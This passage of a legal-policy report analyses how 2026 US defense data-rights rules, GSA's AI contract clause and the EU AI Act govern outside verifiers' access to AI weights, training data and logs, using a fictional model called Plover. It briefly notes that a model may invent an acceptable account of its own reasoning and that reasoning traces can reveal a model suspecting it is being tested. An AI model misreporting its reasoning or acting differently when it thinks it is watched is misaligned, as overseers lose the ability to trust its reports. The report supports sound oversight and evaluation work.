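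The court held that this presumption applies only to challenges about funding. FlightSafety's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that, under the company's theory, the government could not challenge a legend saying the government had no rights in a privately funded drawing. A marking binds the government until a challenge succeeds, so a developer could have cancelled the government's license by writing a false legend. This objection is convincing, and FlightSafety had no good answer to it.

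FlightSafety also argued that the government could use the drawings only for operation, maintenance, installation and training, and not to buy more equipment from someone else. Dyk found no such limit. The four purposes determine which data the rule covers, but they do not restrict how the government may use that data. If a commercial sensor on Sandpiper came with maintenance drawings in this category, a verifier should therefore be able to use them to look for design faults, even though its review was not maintenance.

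The court then found problems with the wording of the markings. "Proprietary" implied that the government had to keep the drawings confidential, which contradicted its right to disclose them. FlightSafety had argued that the word commonly refers to trade secrets, but that meaning also implied confidentiality. "Rights Reserved" did not identify which rights the company was keeping. The copyright notice omitted the government's license and, unlike Boeing's notice, was not limited to third parties. The third marking cited inapplicable regulations, which made the scope of the government's rights unclear.

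Companies may still mark commercial data after the ruling. The court held only that "markings that impair the government's rights are impermissible," and it recognized that developers need accurate markings to protect themselves. Under the 2026 commercial clause, neither the government nor anyone it gave the data to is liable for releasing unmarked technical data. A supplier that dropped all its notices to avoid a dispute could therefore lose its remedy if a verifier published one of its drawings.

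The Department of War still applies the same challenge procedure to commercial technical data, so the decision should remain useful under the new rules. It does not extend to commercial software, where the developer's license sets the terms.

### Files with conflicting notices

Suppose the steering code reaches the verifier in a package with the correct government purpose rights legend, but a comment at the top of each file reads "Company Confidential: Do Not Copy." The official legend and the list attached to the contract are better evidence of the license than the comment. The verifier still should not delete the comment or decide on its own that the comment has no effect. Only the contracting officer can require the developer to correct the marking and, if the developer does not, strike it.

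The verifier should send the officer a list of the affected files and ask for a written answer on which license applies and what the verifier may do. Until the answer arrives, the verifier should follow the narrower notice where it can. For the steering code, that might mean reading the files without copying them into an analysis tool. If the developer later sued, the officer's answer would help show that the verifier had acted with the government's permission, though it might not fully protect the verifier if the officer was wrong.

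Resolving these questions can take up much of a short review. A program office could avoid most of the delay by checking the markings against the contract's list when it receives the code from the developer, before it hires the verifier.

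## Whether the 2026 defense clauses reach AI weights and training data

The data-rights definitions that took effect in February 2026 cover source code, manuals and databases but do not mention AI models. A program office that wants an outside firm to examine a model has to work out which of these older categories each part of the model belongs to.

Suppose the Sandpiper program office wants a language model to read maintenance reports and warn of recurring faults. It chooses Plover, a fictional model that its developer already licenses to airlines. The office worries that Plover may miss rare but dangerous faults, so it plans to hire a verifier to test the model.

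### The parts of a model

Developers build a model by running training code over a large collection of examples. The code adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's answers. Separate inference code then loads the finished weights and uses them to answer questions. The table gives the most likely class for each part, leaving aside for now whether the model is commercial.

| Part | Likely class | Main doubt |
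|---|---|---|
| Training code | Software | Very little |
| Inference code | Software | Very little |
| Weights | Software | A file of numbers also resembles a database |
| Training data | Database, and technical data if the content is scientific or technical | Ordinary text and pictures may belong to neither class |
| Evaluation results | Technical data | A summary for managers may be management information |
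| Logs | Depends on the content | Training settings might help someone recreate the model, which would make them software |

### Two readings of the weights

The Department of War defines software to include formulae, algorithms and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced, recreated, or recompiled." Plover's weights seem to fit this definition, because the inference code could not give a useful answer without them and nobody could rebuild the working model from the code alone. The weights also serve as the constants in a very long formula.

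The older rules give this reading some support. DFARS Subpart 227.72, which the 2026 text replaces, directed officials to plan for any software libraries that a program's source code calls and needs to operate. Weights have a similar role, since the inference code loads them and cannot work without them.

There is also a reasonable argument that the weights are a database. The Department of War defines a database as a collection of data "recorded in a form capable of being processed by a computer," which describes a file of weights quite well. Plover needs its weights to work, but that does not by itself make them software. Sandpiper's navigation module also needs its terrain map, and the map is still a database. The definitions of software and database do not settle which category the weights belong to, because each only excludes the other.

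Weights are probably better read as software. An engineer can look up the height of a hill in the terrain map and use it without the navigation module, but a single weight means nothing outside the model's calculations. Evans and Conroy (2024), two lawyers at the firm Steptoe, assumed the same in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, where they gave "updated parameters," or changed weights, as an example of a modification to code. This is only modest support, because they were discussing civilian contracts and did not argue the point. A program office would be safer with a contract that expressly classifies the weights.

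### Consequences of the classification

If the developer had built Plover for the military at its own expense and never offered it to anyone else, Plover would be noncommercial. The government's rights would then depend on how the weights are classified.

| Subject | Weights as software | Weights as technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard license | Restricted rights | Limited rights, unless an exception applies |
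| Legend | Restricted rights | Limited rights |
| Government's own use | One computer at a time | No limit on computers |
| Disclosure for review | Service contractors that correct faults, and reviewers engaged in management and oversight | Covered Government support contractors |
| Government's notice to the developer | Required, with no stated deadline | Required before disclosure |
| Reverse engineering under the standard agreement | Forbidden | Depends on the attached conditions |

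Large models often run on many processors at once, so a one-computer limit could prevent even the government from using Plover properly. The contract would have to allow use on more than one computer.

The ban on reverse engineering could also hinder a verifier. To find out why Plover ignores certain faults, the verifier might trace the internal calculations behind an answer, or retrain a copy to see how easily its behavior changes. Either test might count as reverse engineering, and retraining might also count as enhancing the software, which the standard agreement forbids too. The limitations clause restricts both tests less.

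The greatest danger for the developer is that the government gets unlimited rights in technical data needed for operation, no matter who paid for it. Plover cannot operate without its weights, so if the weights counted as technical data, the government could claim the right to give them to anyone, including a rival developer.

Evans and Conroy reported that the Defense Department had historically read the equivalent exception for commercial products very broadly, and they thought the department might try to apply it to datasets. A developer could answer that the exception covers only the instructions people need to run a product, not its working parts. That reading is sensible, but the exception is not expressly limited to such instructions. Developers therefore have a strong reason to insist that weights are software.

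The parties can avoid most of this uncertainty with a special license that names the weights, identifies who may examine them and sets the number of computers.

### Training data

Plover's training data might include engine readings, airline maintenance records, news articles and novels. Together they form a database, so they are not software. They are technical data only to the extent that they record scientific or technical information. The engine readings clearly do, and the maintenance records probably do where they describe faults and repairs, but the novels do not.

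For technical data that does not relate to an item, component or process, the license depends on who paid to create the data. If the developer collected the engine readings at its own expense and had to deliver them under a noncommercial contract, the government would probably get limited rights. A verifier that qualified as a covered Government support contractor could then examine them.

The novels and news articles fall outside both classes, so the standard clauses give the government no license to them and no way to share them with a verifier. Evans and Conroy suggested that defense contractors consider using this argument to withhold valuable datasets from the government. Their example was a database of claims for public benefits and how an agency resolved them. A developer has good reason to protect its dataset, because anyone who has it could train a similar model without the original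 source code.

The same argument could hinder a review. If the verifier wanted to know whether Plover's training data contained enough examples of rare faults, the developer might call the whole collection nontechnical. The program office should ask for a breakdown by type of material, because engine readings are still technical data even when they are stored with novels.

The Department of War tells contracting officers to negotiate a license if the government needs to copy books, films, pictures or similar works created outside a government contract. The recommended terms let the government authorize others to use the works for government purposes, which would cover a verifier. The developer can grant this license only if it holds the necessary rights.

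An inspection can affect the government's rights in a database. Under defense contracts, the government can use those rights only after delivery, but Evans and Conroy warned that delivery may happen in unexpected ways, including through unrestricted government audits of quality or vulnerabilities. A developer that allows a safety audit of its training data will probably want to specify in the contract that the audit is not a delivery. The program office can accept that if the verifier may still run its tests and keep the results.

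### Copyrighted material belonging to others

Under clause 7989, a developer may not include someone else's copyrighted material in a deliverable unless it has obtained a suitable license for the government or the contracting officer has approved in writing. If it has a license, it must attach a statement of the terms to the delivery. The officer should approve unlicensed material only if the government cannot meet its needs without it, or if the savings outweigh the lack of a license.

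Suppose a publisher let Plover's developer use 50,000 repair manuals only for training. If the contract required delivery of the training data, the developer would have to ask the publisher for broader permission or ask the contracting officer to accept the manuals without a license. The officer's approval would let the developer deliver the manuals, but it would not give a verifier the publisher's permission to copy them.

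The program office may not foresee this problem, because the list of restrictions in a bid does not have to include those based solely on copyright. The developer could therefore properly leave the manuals off the list. An office that expects to need the training data should ask separately who owns it.

Whether the rule applies is less clear when the developer delivers only the weights, because the clause does not define what it means to "incorporate" copyrighted material. If Plover could reproduce long passages from the manuals, the publisher could plausibly argue that the weights incorporate them. The argument is weaker if the manuals only influenced Plover's answers about engines in general. Applying the rule to every work used in training could require licenses from a great many owners, so developers would resist it.

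### Evaluation results and logs

If a noncommercial contract required tests of Plover, the government would have unlimited rights in the results. A contract for only a commercial license would not normally include the clause that grants those rights. The program office should instead order the tests in the verifier's contract and state there that the government may use and share the results. It should also check whether the license restricts what customers may publish about Plover's performance.

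Logs are more sensitive because they may reveal how a contractor gets good answers from a model. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that records of a model's intermediate steps capture the contractor's prompts and working methods, which a competitor could copy. The article criticizes a clause proposed for civilian purchases, but a verifier trying to explain Plover's mistakes would want the same records. It gives no example of a competitor exploiting them, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

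IPWatchdog also warns that a model asked to summarize its own reasoning may invent an acceptable explanation, so a verifier should ask for the original logs. The defense rules have no separate class for logs or model answers, although a general guide for AI suppliers on the legal site Mondaq lists outputs among the deliverables in which the government may seek rights. A log of Plover's internal calculations is probably technical data, while a record of which employees used Plover is probably administrative information, which the standard licenses do not cover.

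Evans and Conroy rely heavily on commercial status to protect a model from the default rules. IPWatchdog warns that a contractor can keep its software on its own servers and still reveal its methods through the logs. The two positions are compatible, but a developer that negotiates only over the weights may overlook what the logs reveal.

### Commercial models

The developer already licenses Plover to airlines, so Plover is very probably commercial software. Under Department of War rules, the developer's license still determines the government's rights in such software, even if the government paid for part of the development. The older DFARS wording gave the government "only" the rights in the license. The 2026 text drops "only", but this probably makes no practical difference because the rules offer no other source of rights.

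Restricted rights apply only to noncommercial software, so the government lacks the standard permission to share commercial software with service contractors and covered Government support contractors. This is a larger obstacle to outside review than the classification of the weights. A verifier may meet every condition for support contractor status and still have no right to see Plover's weights. If the license forbids customers to share copies, the program office needs the developer's consent.

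Clause 7990 lets the government give commercial technical data to a covered Government support contractor without the supplier's permission, though the supplier may require a direct nondisclosure agreement. Clause 7994 contains matching duties for the support contractor. Neither clause has an equivalent provision for commercial software.

As a result, the verifier could receive confidential drawings of a commercial sensor on the Sandpiper aircraft, but not the weights of the commercial model that interprets the sensor's readings. This difference comes from the limits of the original exception for support contractors, and it is hard to justify on safety grounds.

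A program office might try to use the more generous rule by calling Plover's weights commercial technical data. It would first have to establish that the weights are a database, and then show that they relate to a commercial product or commercial service. Clause 7990 excludes commercial software from both of those terms. The office would have a better chance with a model sold as part of a physical product, such as an engine monitor.

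Some developers sell only network access to their models and never give customers the weights. The defense definition of commercial software requires that someone has sold, leased or licensed the software to the public, or offered to. According to Evans and Conroy, the civilian definition also accepts software offered as a service. A program office could argue that weights no customer has ever received are noncommercial under the defense definition. The developer would reply that its customers have a license to use the software wherever the copy is stored. The developer's argument seems stronger, and even if the program office won, it would still have to persuade the developer to deliver the weights.

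The case for treating training code as noncommercial is stronger, because the developer may never have offered it to anyone. But that would not help the office much, because it still cannot demand technical information that a commercial supplier does not customarily give the public.

The program office can still try to negotiate further rights, which the contract must list. Any agreement should also state the verifier's duties, because the limitations clause ties its duties to particular legends and has no paragraph for software under an ordinary commercial license.

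### Plover developed at private expense

Suppose Plover's developer spent $200 million of its own money on the model and delivers a copy of the weights to run on the Defense Department's servers. One commercial license covers the whole model, so no one needs to divide the model into portions. The license allows internal use and forbids sharing.

Government engineers may test Plover as far as the license permits. The verifier may receive the weights only if the developer agrees. It could buy ordinary access, as an airline would, and try the public version on sample reports. That might reveal some missed faults, but the department's copy could be a different version, and the verifier could not examine the model's internal calculations.

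### Plover fine-tuned with contract money

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Suppose the department pays the developer another $3 million, charged directly to the contract, to fine-tune Plover on 40,000 Sandpiper maintenance reports. The program office supplies the reports, so it can normally give them to the verifier itself, but the rights in the new weights are much less clear.

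Plover remains commercial if the change is only a "minor modification," meaning either that it does not significantly alter the software's nongovernmental function or that it is of a type suppliers customarily provide in the commercial marketplace. If airlines already pay for the same kind of fine-tuning, the developer has a strong case. The commercial license would continue to govern, and the department's $3 million would not give the verifier any right to inspect the weights.

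However, the department could require information documenting the changes it paid for. For Plover, this might include the training settings and a list of the reports used. The contract should specify whether the verifier may see this information, because the department's power to require it does not determine who else may have it.

If the department pays to fine-tune Plover for a task with no civilian counterpart, such as interpreting intercepted military messages, and the developer offers nothing similar to businesses, however, the modified model would probably be noncommercial. The funding test would then apply to the smallest portion of the software that officials can practicably separate, and the result could depend on how the engineers fine-tuned the model.

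If fine-tuning slightly changes the original weights throughout the model, the new version combines private and public investment. The government would probably get government purpose rights in all the new weights, even though it paid only about 1.5 percent of the $203 million total. It could then give the complete modified model to a verifier.

**Adding an adapter.** Engineers can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights used with them. Contract money paid for the whole adapter, so the government would probably have unlimited rights in it. The original weights would still count as privately funded, and the developer might still supply them under its commercial license. The verifier could study the adapter freely but would need the original weights to see what it does.

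The developer's choice of engineering method could therefore determine whether an outside firm may examine the complete model. A program office should settle the firm's access before the developer makes that choice.

After altering the original weights, the developer might try to separate the portions by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, offering the government unlimited rights in the differences, and claiming restricted rights in the rest. Evans and Conroy doubted that developers could easily do this. They noted that retraining may change relatively few parts of a neural network (a model that learns by adjusting weights), but that a contractor may lack the records to prove it and generally bears the burden of proof.

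A developer can address the concern about records by keeping copies of the weights from before and after the work and comparing them to show exactly which numbers changed. It would still struggle to show what each change does. The regulation's example of a separable portion is a subroutine that performs a specific function, and a file of small numerical differences does not much resemble one. The government would therefore have the better claim to rights in the new weights as a whole.

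If the developer built its next model from the modified weights, the government would keep any rights it already had in them, and under a noncommercial contract the developer could not charge for those rights again. Evans and Conroy warned that a contractor unable to identify the publicly funded parts might be accused of misrepresentation or false claims.

They advised contractors with valuable datasets to consider offering only static models, which do not keep learning during the contract, or making clear that any updates to the datasets happen outside the contract. This would limit the government's rights, but a static model also helps outside review, because the verifier can test one version of Plover and know that the department is still using it when the report arrives.

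## Confidentiality terms for AI buyers and outside evaluators in 2026

Under the defense rules, access to a commercial AI model depends mostly on the developer's license. For civilian agencies, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts for commercial products and services, has now issued a clause written for language models, 552.239-7001. The clause mainly covers the data that agencies put into a model and get out of it, so it places most secrecy duties on the developer, whereas the defense nondisclosure agreement places them on the verifier.

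GSA published two drafts before it issued the clause on September 28, 2026. Each version changed what an agency could learn about a model, and so what it could share with an outside verifier.

### The March draft

GSA released its first draft in March as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. Comments were due by April 3. In its notice to suppliers, GSA (2026) promised to consider them but not to respond formally.

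GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government ownership of all "Government Data," meaning whatever it submitted to the model and whatever the model produced. If the civilian agency that maps wildfires with Sandpiper aircraft subscribed to Plover to read its maintenance reports under these terms, the agency would own the reports, Plover's warnings about them, and any logs that revealed how it used the model. The developer would keep ownership of the underlying model.

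The government would also have owned "Custom Developments," which included any model the developer fine-tuned specifically for the government under the contract. Unlike the defense rules, GSA's draft did not base the government's rights on who had paid for development.

Ownership would not have guaranteed the agency a copy of the fine-tuned weights. The draft required tools for exporting documents, conversation histories and other government content, but did not expressly require the developer to deliver a custom model. The developer had to delete the custom model when the contract ended unless the government directed otherwise in writing. A verifier asked a year later to explain a missed fault might have found that no copy existed.

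The draft also excluded the developer's earlier intellectual property from Custom Developments, but included no way to separate the two when fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model. The agency would have owned the new version of Plover while the developer still owned the base model inside it.

#### Use of the model and its documents

The government's license covered "any lawful Government purpose" and allowed authorized contractors to use the model, so an agency could have given a verifier an account and asked it to test Plover. But the license provided access through "agreed-upon methods," which a developer could satisfy with a network connection. It gave neither the agency nor the verifier a right to the weights.

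One term would have barred the model from refusing requests based on the developer's discretionary policies, although the developer would not have had to retrain it. This might have helped a verifier whose safety tests included questions that a developer normally blocks, but it would also have overridden safeguards the developer had adopted for good reasons.

Developers had to supply existing commercial documentation on request, "under appropriate confidentiality protections," but did not have to write a new technical report for each customer. The documentation covered the model's decision-making logic, its known biases and limitations, the developer's methods for testing bias, and anything else the government needed to evaluate performance and risk.

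The draft then forbade the government to disclose confidential documentation "absent specific legal requirements," with no exception for an outside reviewer. The wildfire agency could have read how the developer tested Plover but might have been unable to show those methods to the verifier it had hired to check them. The agency could have argued that sharing a file with its own contractor is not disclosure. But before 2009 the Defense Department held that sharing with support contractors was disclosure, so a verifier would have been unwise to depend on that argument.

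GSA allowed the parties to revise some terms for an individual order, including the license and the rules on handling data, but not the paragraphs on documentation and government testing. An agency and a willing developer therefore could not have used that permission to add an exception for the verifier.

#### Tests the government could run

The draft's testing right was more useful. It let the government run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and required the developer to provide the interfaces. The tests would apply to the model "as deployed and configured for government users," so a verifier would have examined the version its client used.

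The government would have owned the benchmarks and test methods and would not have had to reveal them to the developer. The developer could not train a model on Government Data, and its employees could look at that data only when strictly necessary. These restrictions would have helped keep the test scores reliable, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being any better at the job.

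#### Objections to the draft

Trade associations objected to most of this. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, warned that the draft could limit agencies' access to commercial AI and departed from recent federal guidance. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of commercial suppliers, listed intellectual property, documentation and government evaluations among its members' concerns. It argued that burdensome terms would drive companies out of the market and leave the government "less, not more, secure."

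The draft's ban on foreign AI components also drew heavy criticism. It would have covered any component that a non-U.S. entity had made, developed or controlled, and complying with that is difficult in a field that relies on shared open-source code.

The complaint about the license was reasonable, since most customers don't get the right to use a commercial product for any lawful purpose, free of the supplier's usage policies. The documentation duty was less burdensome because developers already write the documents it covered, and the draft required the government to keep them confidential.

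### The June draft

GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on June 17 and took comments until August 3. It wanted feedback before deciding whether to proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both, according to its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

The new version applied only when a language model would process Government Data. It exempted models built into common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase. GSA also dropped the rule against refusals (Mondaq, *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026) and replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models.

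Two changes protected the developer's secrets. The first recognized the developer's ownership of "Background Data," which covered material from outside the contract. The second exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

That exemption would have made outside review harder. Under the March draft, the wildfire agency could read a confidential account of Plover's testing but might not be able to share it. Under the June draft, the developer could have called the account a trade secret and withheld it from the agency as well. A nondisclosure agreement with the verifier would not have helped, because the agency would have had nothing to pass on.

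Suppliers objected most strongly to how the June draft spread duties along the supply chain. It defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and required the main contractor to impose separate terms on each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would apply to companies that might not be parties to the government's contract.

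PSC welcomed the narrower license but called the new duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model and may never handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia likewise wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The objection was sound, and GSA largely accepted it.

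Open-weight models raise fewer confidentiality problems for a verifier, which can download the weights and study them without seeing anyone's trade secrets. The verifier would still need the agency's settings and any fine-tuned weights to examine the system in use.

### The clause issued in September

According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the clause as a class deviation. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another chance to comment. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on October 19.

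Contracts signed earlier may not contain the clause. Under the general rule in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a contracting officer may add such changes to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration," meaning the contractor gets something of value in return. An agency that subscribed to Plover in August should therefore check its contract before promising a verifier any rights under the clause.

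The table shows how the main terms changed.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any purchase of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | A language model processes Government Data | The model is a material feature of the purchase, and Government Data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Developer's own material | Keeps the underlying model | Also keeps Background Data "in its original form" | Keeps Background Data even if the work modifies it |
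| Documentation | Existing documents on request, kept confidential | Exception for trade secrets | Documents and testing methods still due on request |
| Suspension of use | Until the developer fixes the problem | Until the developer fixes the problem | At any time |

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause does not apply when the contractor uses a language model only for internal work or when the model is incidental to the product. If a consulting firm used Plover to help write a report for the wildfire agency, the clause would not give the agency the right to test Plover, even if the report depended heavily on Plover's answers. The contracting officer can specify otherwise, and should consider doing so when an error by the model could affect safety.

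### What a verifier can see under the September clause

FedScoop reports that the clause gives the government the right to run automated tests of a model's safety, accuracy, political slant and any other quality it chooses. A test of whether Plover overlooks rare engine faults should qualify. Because the right belongs to the government, an agency that wants an outside firm to run the tests should name the firm in its order. The clause overrides conflicting commercial agreements, which helps if the developer's standard terms forbid customers from sharing accounts.

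The definition of Government Data also helps a verifier. It covers the model's answers and material submitted "by or on behalf of" the government, which probably includes a verifier's test questions. The agency would then own both the questions and the answers and could let the verifier keep or publish them. The developer could not train its models on the questions without express authorization. If someone stole the questions from the developer's system, the developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

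The word "automated" may limit the kind of testing the clause covers. The clause clearly covers a program that sends Plover 5,000 sample reports and scores the answers, but it may not cover an expert who spends three days questioning the model and basing each question on the last answer. Each method finds faults the other misses, so an agency should ask for permission to use both.

**Records of the model's steps.** Some models search for documents, call other programs or work through a problem in stages before they answer. MeriTalk reports that the clause requires these systems to give the government a summary of their recorded steps through a programming interface and an audit trail. The clause expressly does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That limit may reassure contractors who share IPWatchdog's worry about revealing their methods, but it gives a verifier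 less evidence. For example, the audit trail might show that Plover never opened the relevant engine manual, but it probably would not show why Plover ignored a warning in a manual it did open.

A verifier's right to receive the model's logs and metadata is less certain than its right to receive the model's answers. GSA removed logs and metadata from the definition of the model's output, so the ordering agency no longer clearly owns them. An agency that expects to share them with a verifier should say so in its order.

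Developers must still supply documents and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles," although GSA deleted the list of those principles from the clause. FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* notes that an executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. The material may describe how a developer tests for political bias, which would interest some verifiers but not one checking whether a model misses engine faults.

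**Weights and training data.** The developer keeps the underlying model. Its Background Data now includes information used to "develop or improve" the model, which very probably covers training data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) goes through the clause by subject and lists no government right to inspect the weights or the training data. A verifier still needs the developer's consent to trace Plover's internal calculations or count the rare faults in its training data.

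Fine-tuned weights are a partial exception. The government owns custom developments, so the wildfire agency has a much stronger claim to an adapter trained on its maintenance reports than to Plover's original weights. But when the contract closes, the developer must delete the fine-tuned weights and their backups and derivatives, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If the agency might need the weights to investigate an error later, it should give that direction in advance and arrange for someone to hold a copy.

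The government owns fewer of the improvements that come out of its work than under the June draft, because the developer does not have to assign "general capability gains" that neither incorporate nor reveal Government Data. If engineers adapting Plover for the agency discovered that a different training schedule reduced errors for every customer, the developer could keep the method, and the agency might have no right to describe it to a verifier.

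#### Changes after the review

Developers often replace their models, so a verifier's report can quickly go out of date. The clause requires 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as a new model. If the developer planned to replace Plover on March 31, it would have to tell the agency by March 1. When an outside supplier withdraws a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the supplier's notice.

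The contractor must also notify the government within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. An agency could use these notices to decide when to repeat the verifier's tests. But a contractor can report only the changes it knows about, and a company that resells Plover may know little about what the developer has changed.

If the tests go badly, the government can suspend its use of the model without waiting for the developer to respond. It can also terminate the contract for cause and recover some of the cost of removing the system from the developer, but GSA capped the recovery at 25 percent of the affected order's value.

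#### Who must keep the secrets

The clause requires the contractor to impose data-protection duties on subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, to the extent that they handle Government Data. These duties could apply to a testing company that the developer hires to monitor Plover, but they would not apply to a verifier that the agency hires, because the verifier is not the developer's subcontractor.

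The agency's verifier therefore needs confidentiality terms in its own contract to protect the agency's data and anything the developer supplies in confidence. The developer has good reason to ask for these terms before it opens its audit trail to the verifier, because the Trade Secrets Act probably does not cover the verifier's employees.

### Evaluators who deal directly with developers

Some of the best-known evaluations of frontier models happen outside government purchasing. The evaluator asks the developer for access, and the two agree on terms. The evaluator can sometimes see more this way than an agency could demand under GSA's clause, but the developer can set conditions on what the evaluator publishes.

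METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described such an arrangement in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 before release, let it read the model's reasoning traces (the text it writes while working out an answer) and answered a checklist of questions about the model's development. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other published reports.

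The extra access was valuable because reasoning traces can show that a model suspects it is being tested, which its final answers may not reveal. But a right to approve the text is much stronger than a right to remove trade secrets from it. A developer with approval rights could delay an unfavorable finding or ask for softer wording, and readers would have no way to tell. METR's disclosure at least helped readers judge how much to infer when the report did not mention a subject.

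Government institutes have also relied on voluntary agreements. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement did not set out who could approve a report or what either side could do about a leak.

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and had let the institute see the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. An evaluator can use that access to find out which layer of protection failed. With only an ordinary account, it might see a refusal without knowing what caused it.

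In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a company instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and ask about problems as they arise. They would still need a contract to secure the right to enter the building, open a file or publish a criticism, because a public pledge does not grant those rights to any particular evaluator. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its desk and computer account is in a weak position to negotiate that contract after starting work.

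### Access that a law can require

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. The office may check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or it may investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole.

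The Commission chooses the evaluators, so a developer cannot insist on a friendlier firm. The Commission may appoint experts to act for it, and they must have current technical knowledge and be independent of AI developers. That requirement should exclude anyone who works for a competitor, so a developer has less reason to fear that a rival will see its confidential information.

The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." Article 92 does not name weights or training data. Its wording seems broad enough to cover weights, at least through supervised tools on the developer's computers, but a developer could argue that the evaluation does not require a complete copy. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fine for refusing, which can reach 3 percent of the developer's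 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 78 imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. This includes appointed experts, so the law requires them to protect trade secrets and source code even if they sign nothing. American contracts have to create that duty through a nondisclosure agreement or a limitations clause.

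The same article limits authorities to strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This protects the developer but can make an evaluation harder to check later, much as the destruction date in the defense agreement does.

American states have approached the problem through auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, so outside review would no longer depend on a particular concern arising. The audits' value to the public will depend heavily on who selects the auditor and whether the auditor can examine more than the documents the developer provides.

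The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private organizations designated by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in personal injury lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so a certifier that was strict about access might have lost business to a more lenient one unless the attorney general supervised both closely.

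AB 1405 would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out certain audits. Enrollment can help a customer identify an auditor and report misconduct, but it does not by itself oblige a developer to open its files. An enrolled auditor may still have to negotiate for every document.

### Terms compared

The table describes the September 2026 GSA clause, the evaluators' arrangements at the dates given above and the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

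| Arrangement | Access | Secrecy | Publication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Automated tests, a summary of recorded steps and some documents | Contractor protects Government Data; the verifier's duties depend on its own contract | Agency owns test questions and answers, so it can probably publish them | Government may suspend use or terminate for cause |
| METR and OpenAI, 2025 | Model before release, reasoning traces and answers to a checklist | OpenAI shared sensitive information; full terms not public | OpenAI had to review and approve the report | Not public |
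| US institute's agreements, 2024 | Major new models before and after release | Not in the public announcement | Not in the public announcement | Not in the public announcement |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 78 | Programming interface or other technical means, including source code | Binds the Commission and its experts by law | Neither article requires the experts to publish | Fines for a developer that refuses access |

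## What a nondisclosure agreement for AI weights and training data must cover

The Defense Department wrote its nondisclosure agreement for drawings and ordinary programs, but some of its terms would suit an AI model with little change. For example, a verifier can promise to keep Plover's weights secret in the same words it would use for Sandpiper's navigation code. The terms on use are harder to adapt, because examining a model closely may involve altering it, recording its internal calculations and running it on many processors at once.

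The table covers the agreement's main terms and the extra duties of a covered Government support contractor. "Published" marks a replacement that researchers or AI companies have proposed or already use. "Inferred" marks one based only on reasoning from the defense rules or from how models work.

| Defense term | Fit for a model | Replacement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only for the named contract | Carries over | Also name the model version and the questions | Inferred |
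| No enhancing or reverse engineering | Fails | A list of permitted tests and forbidden purposes | Tests published; purposes inferred |
| One computer at a time | Fails | A named computing system and an allowance | Inferred |
| No sharing without permission | Carries over | Also cover files created during the review | Partly published |
| Prompt notice to the developer | Carries over | No change | Defense agreement |
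| Security measures of the verifier's choice | Too vague | A secure review environment | Published |
| Duties tied to a legend | Fails for unmarked files | A list of files with their hashes | Inferred |
| No use of the material to compete | Too narrow | Conflict rules and cooling-off periods | Published |
| Unlimited indemnity | Too heavy for a small verifier | A cap matched to insurance | Inferred |
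| Developer's right to sue | Carries over | No change | Defense agreement |
| Destruction within 30 days | Incomplete | Proof of deletion and a sealed evidence copy | Inferred |
| No exception for warnings | Missing | Reporting channels and limits on cuts | Partly published |

For a noncommercial model under a special license, the contracting officer could write most of these replacements into the existing form, because paragraph 1(d) has a blank for that license's conditions. Plover is commercial, so its developer, the verifier and the program office would need a separate agreement.

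### Permitted tests

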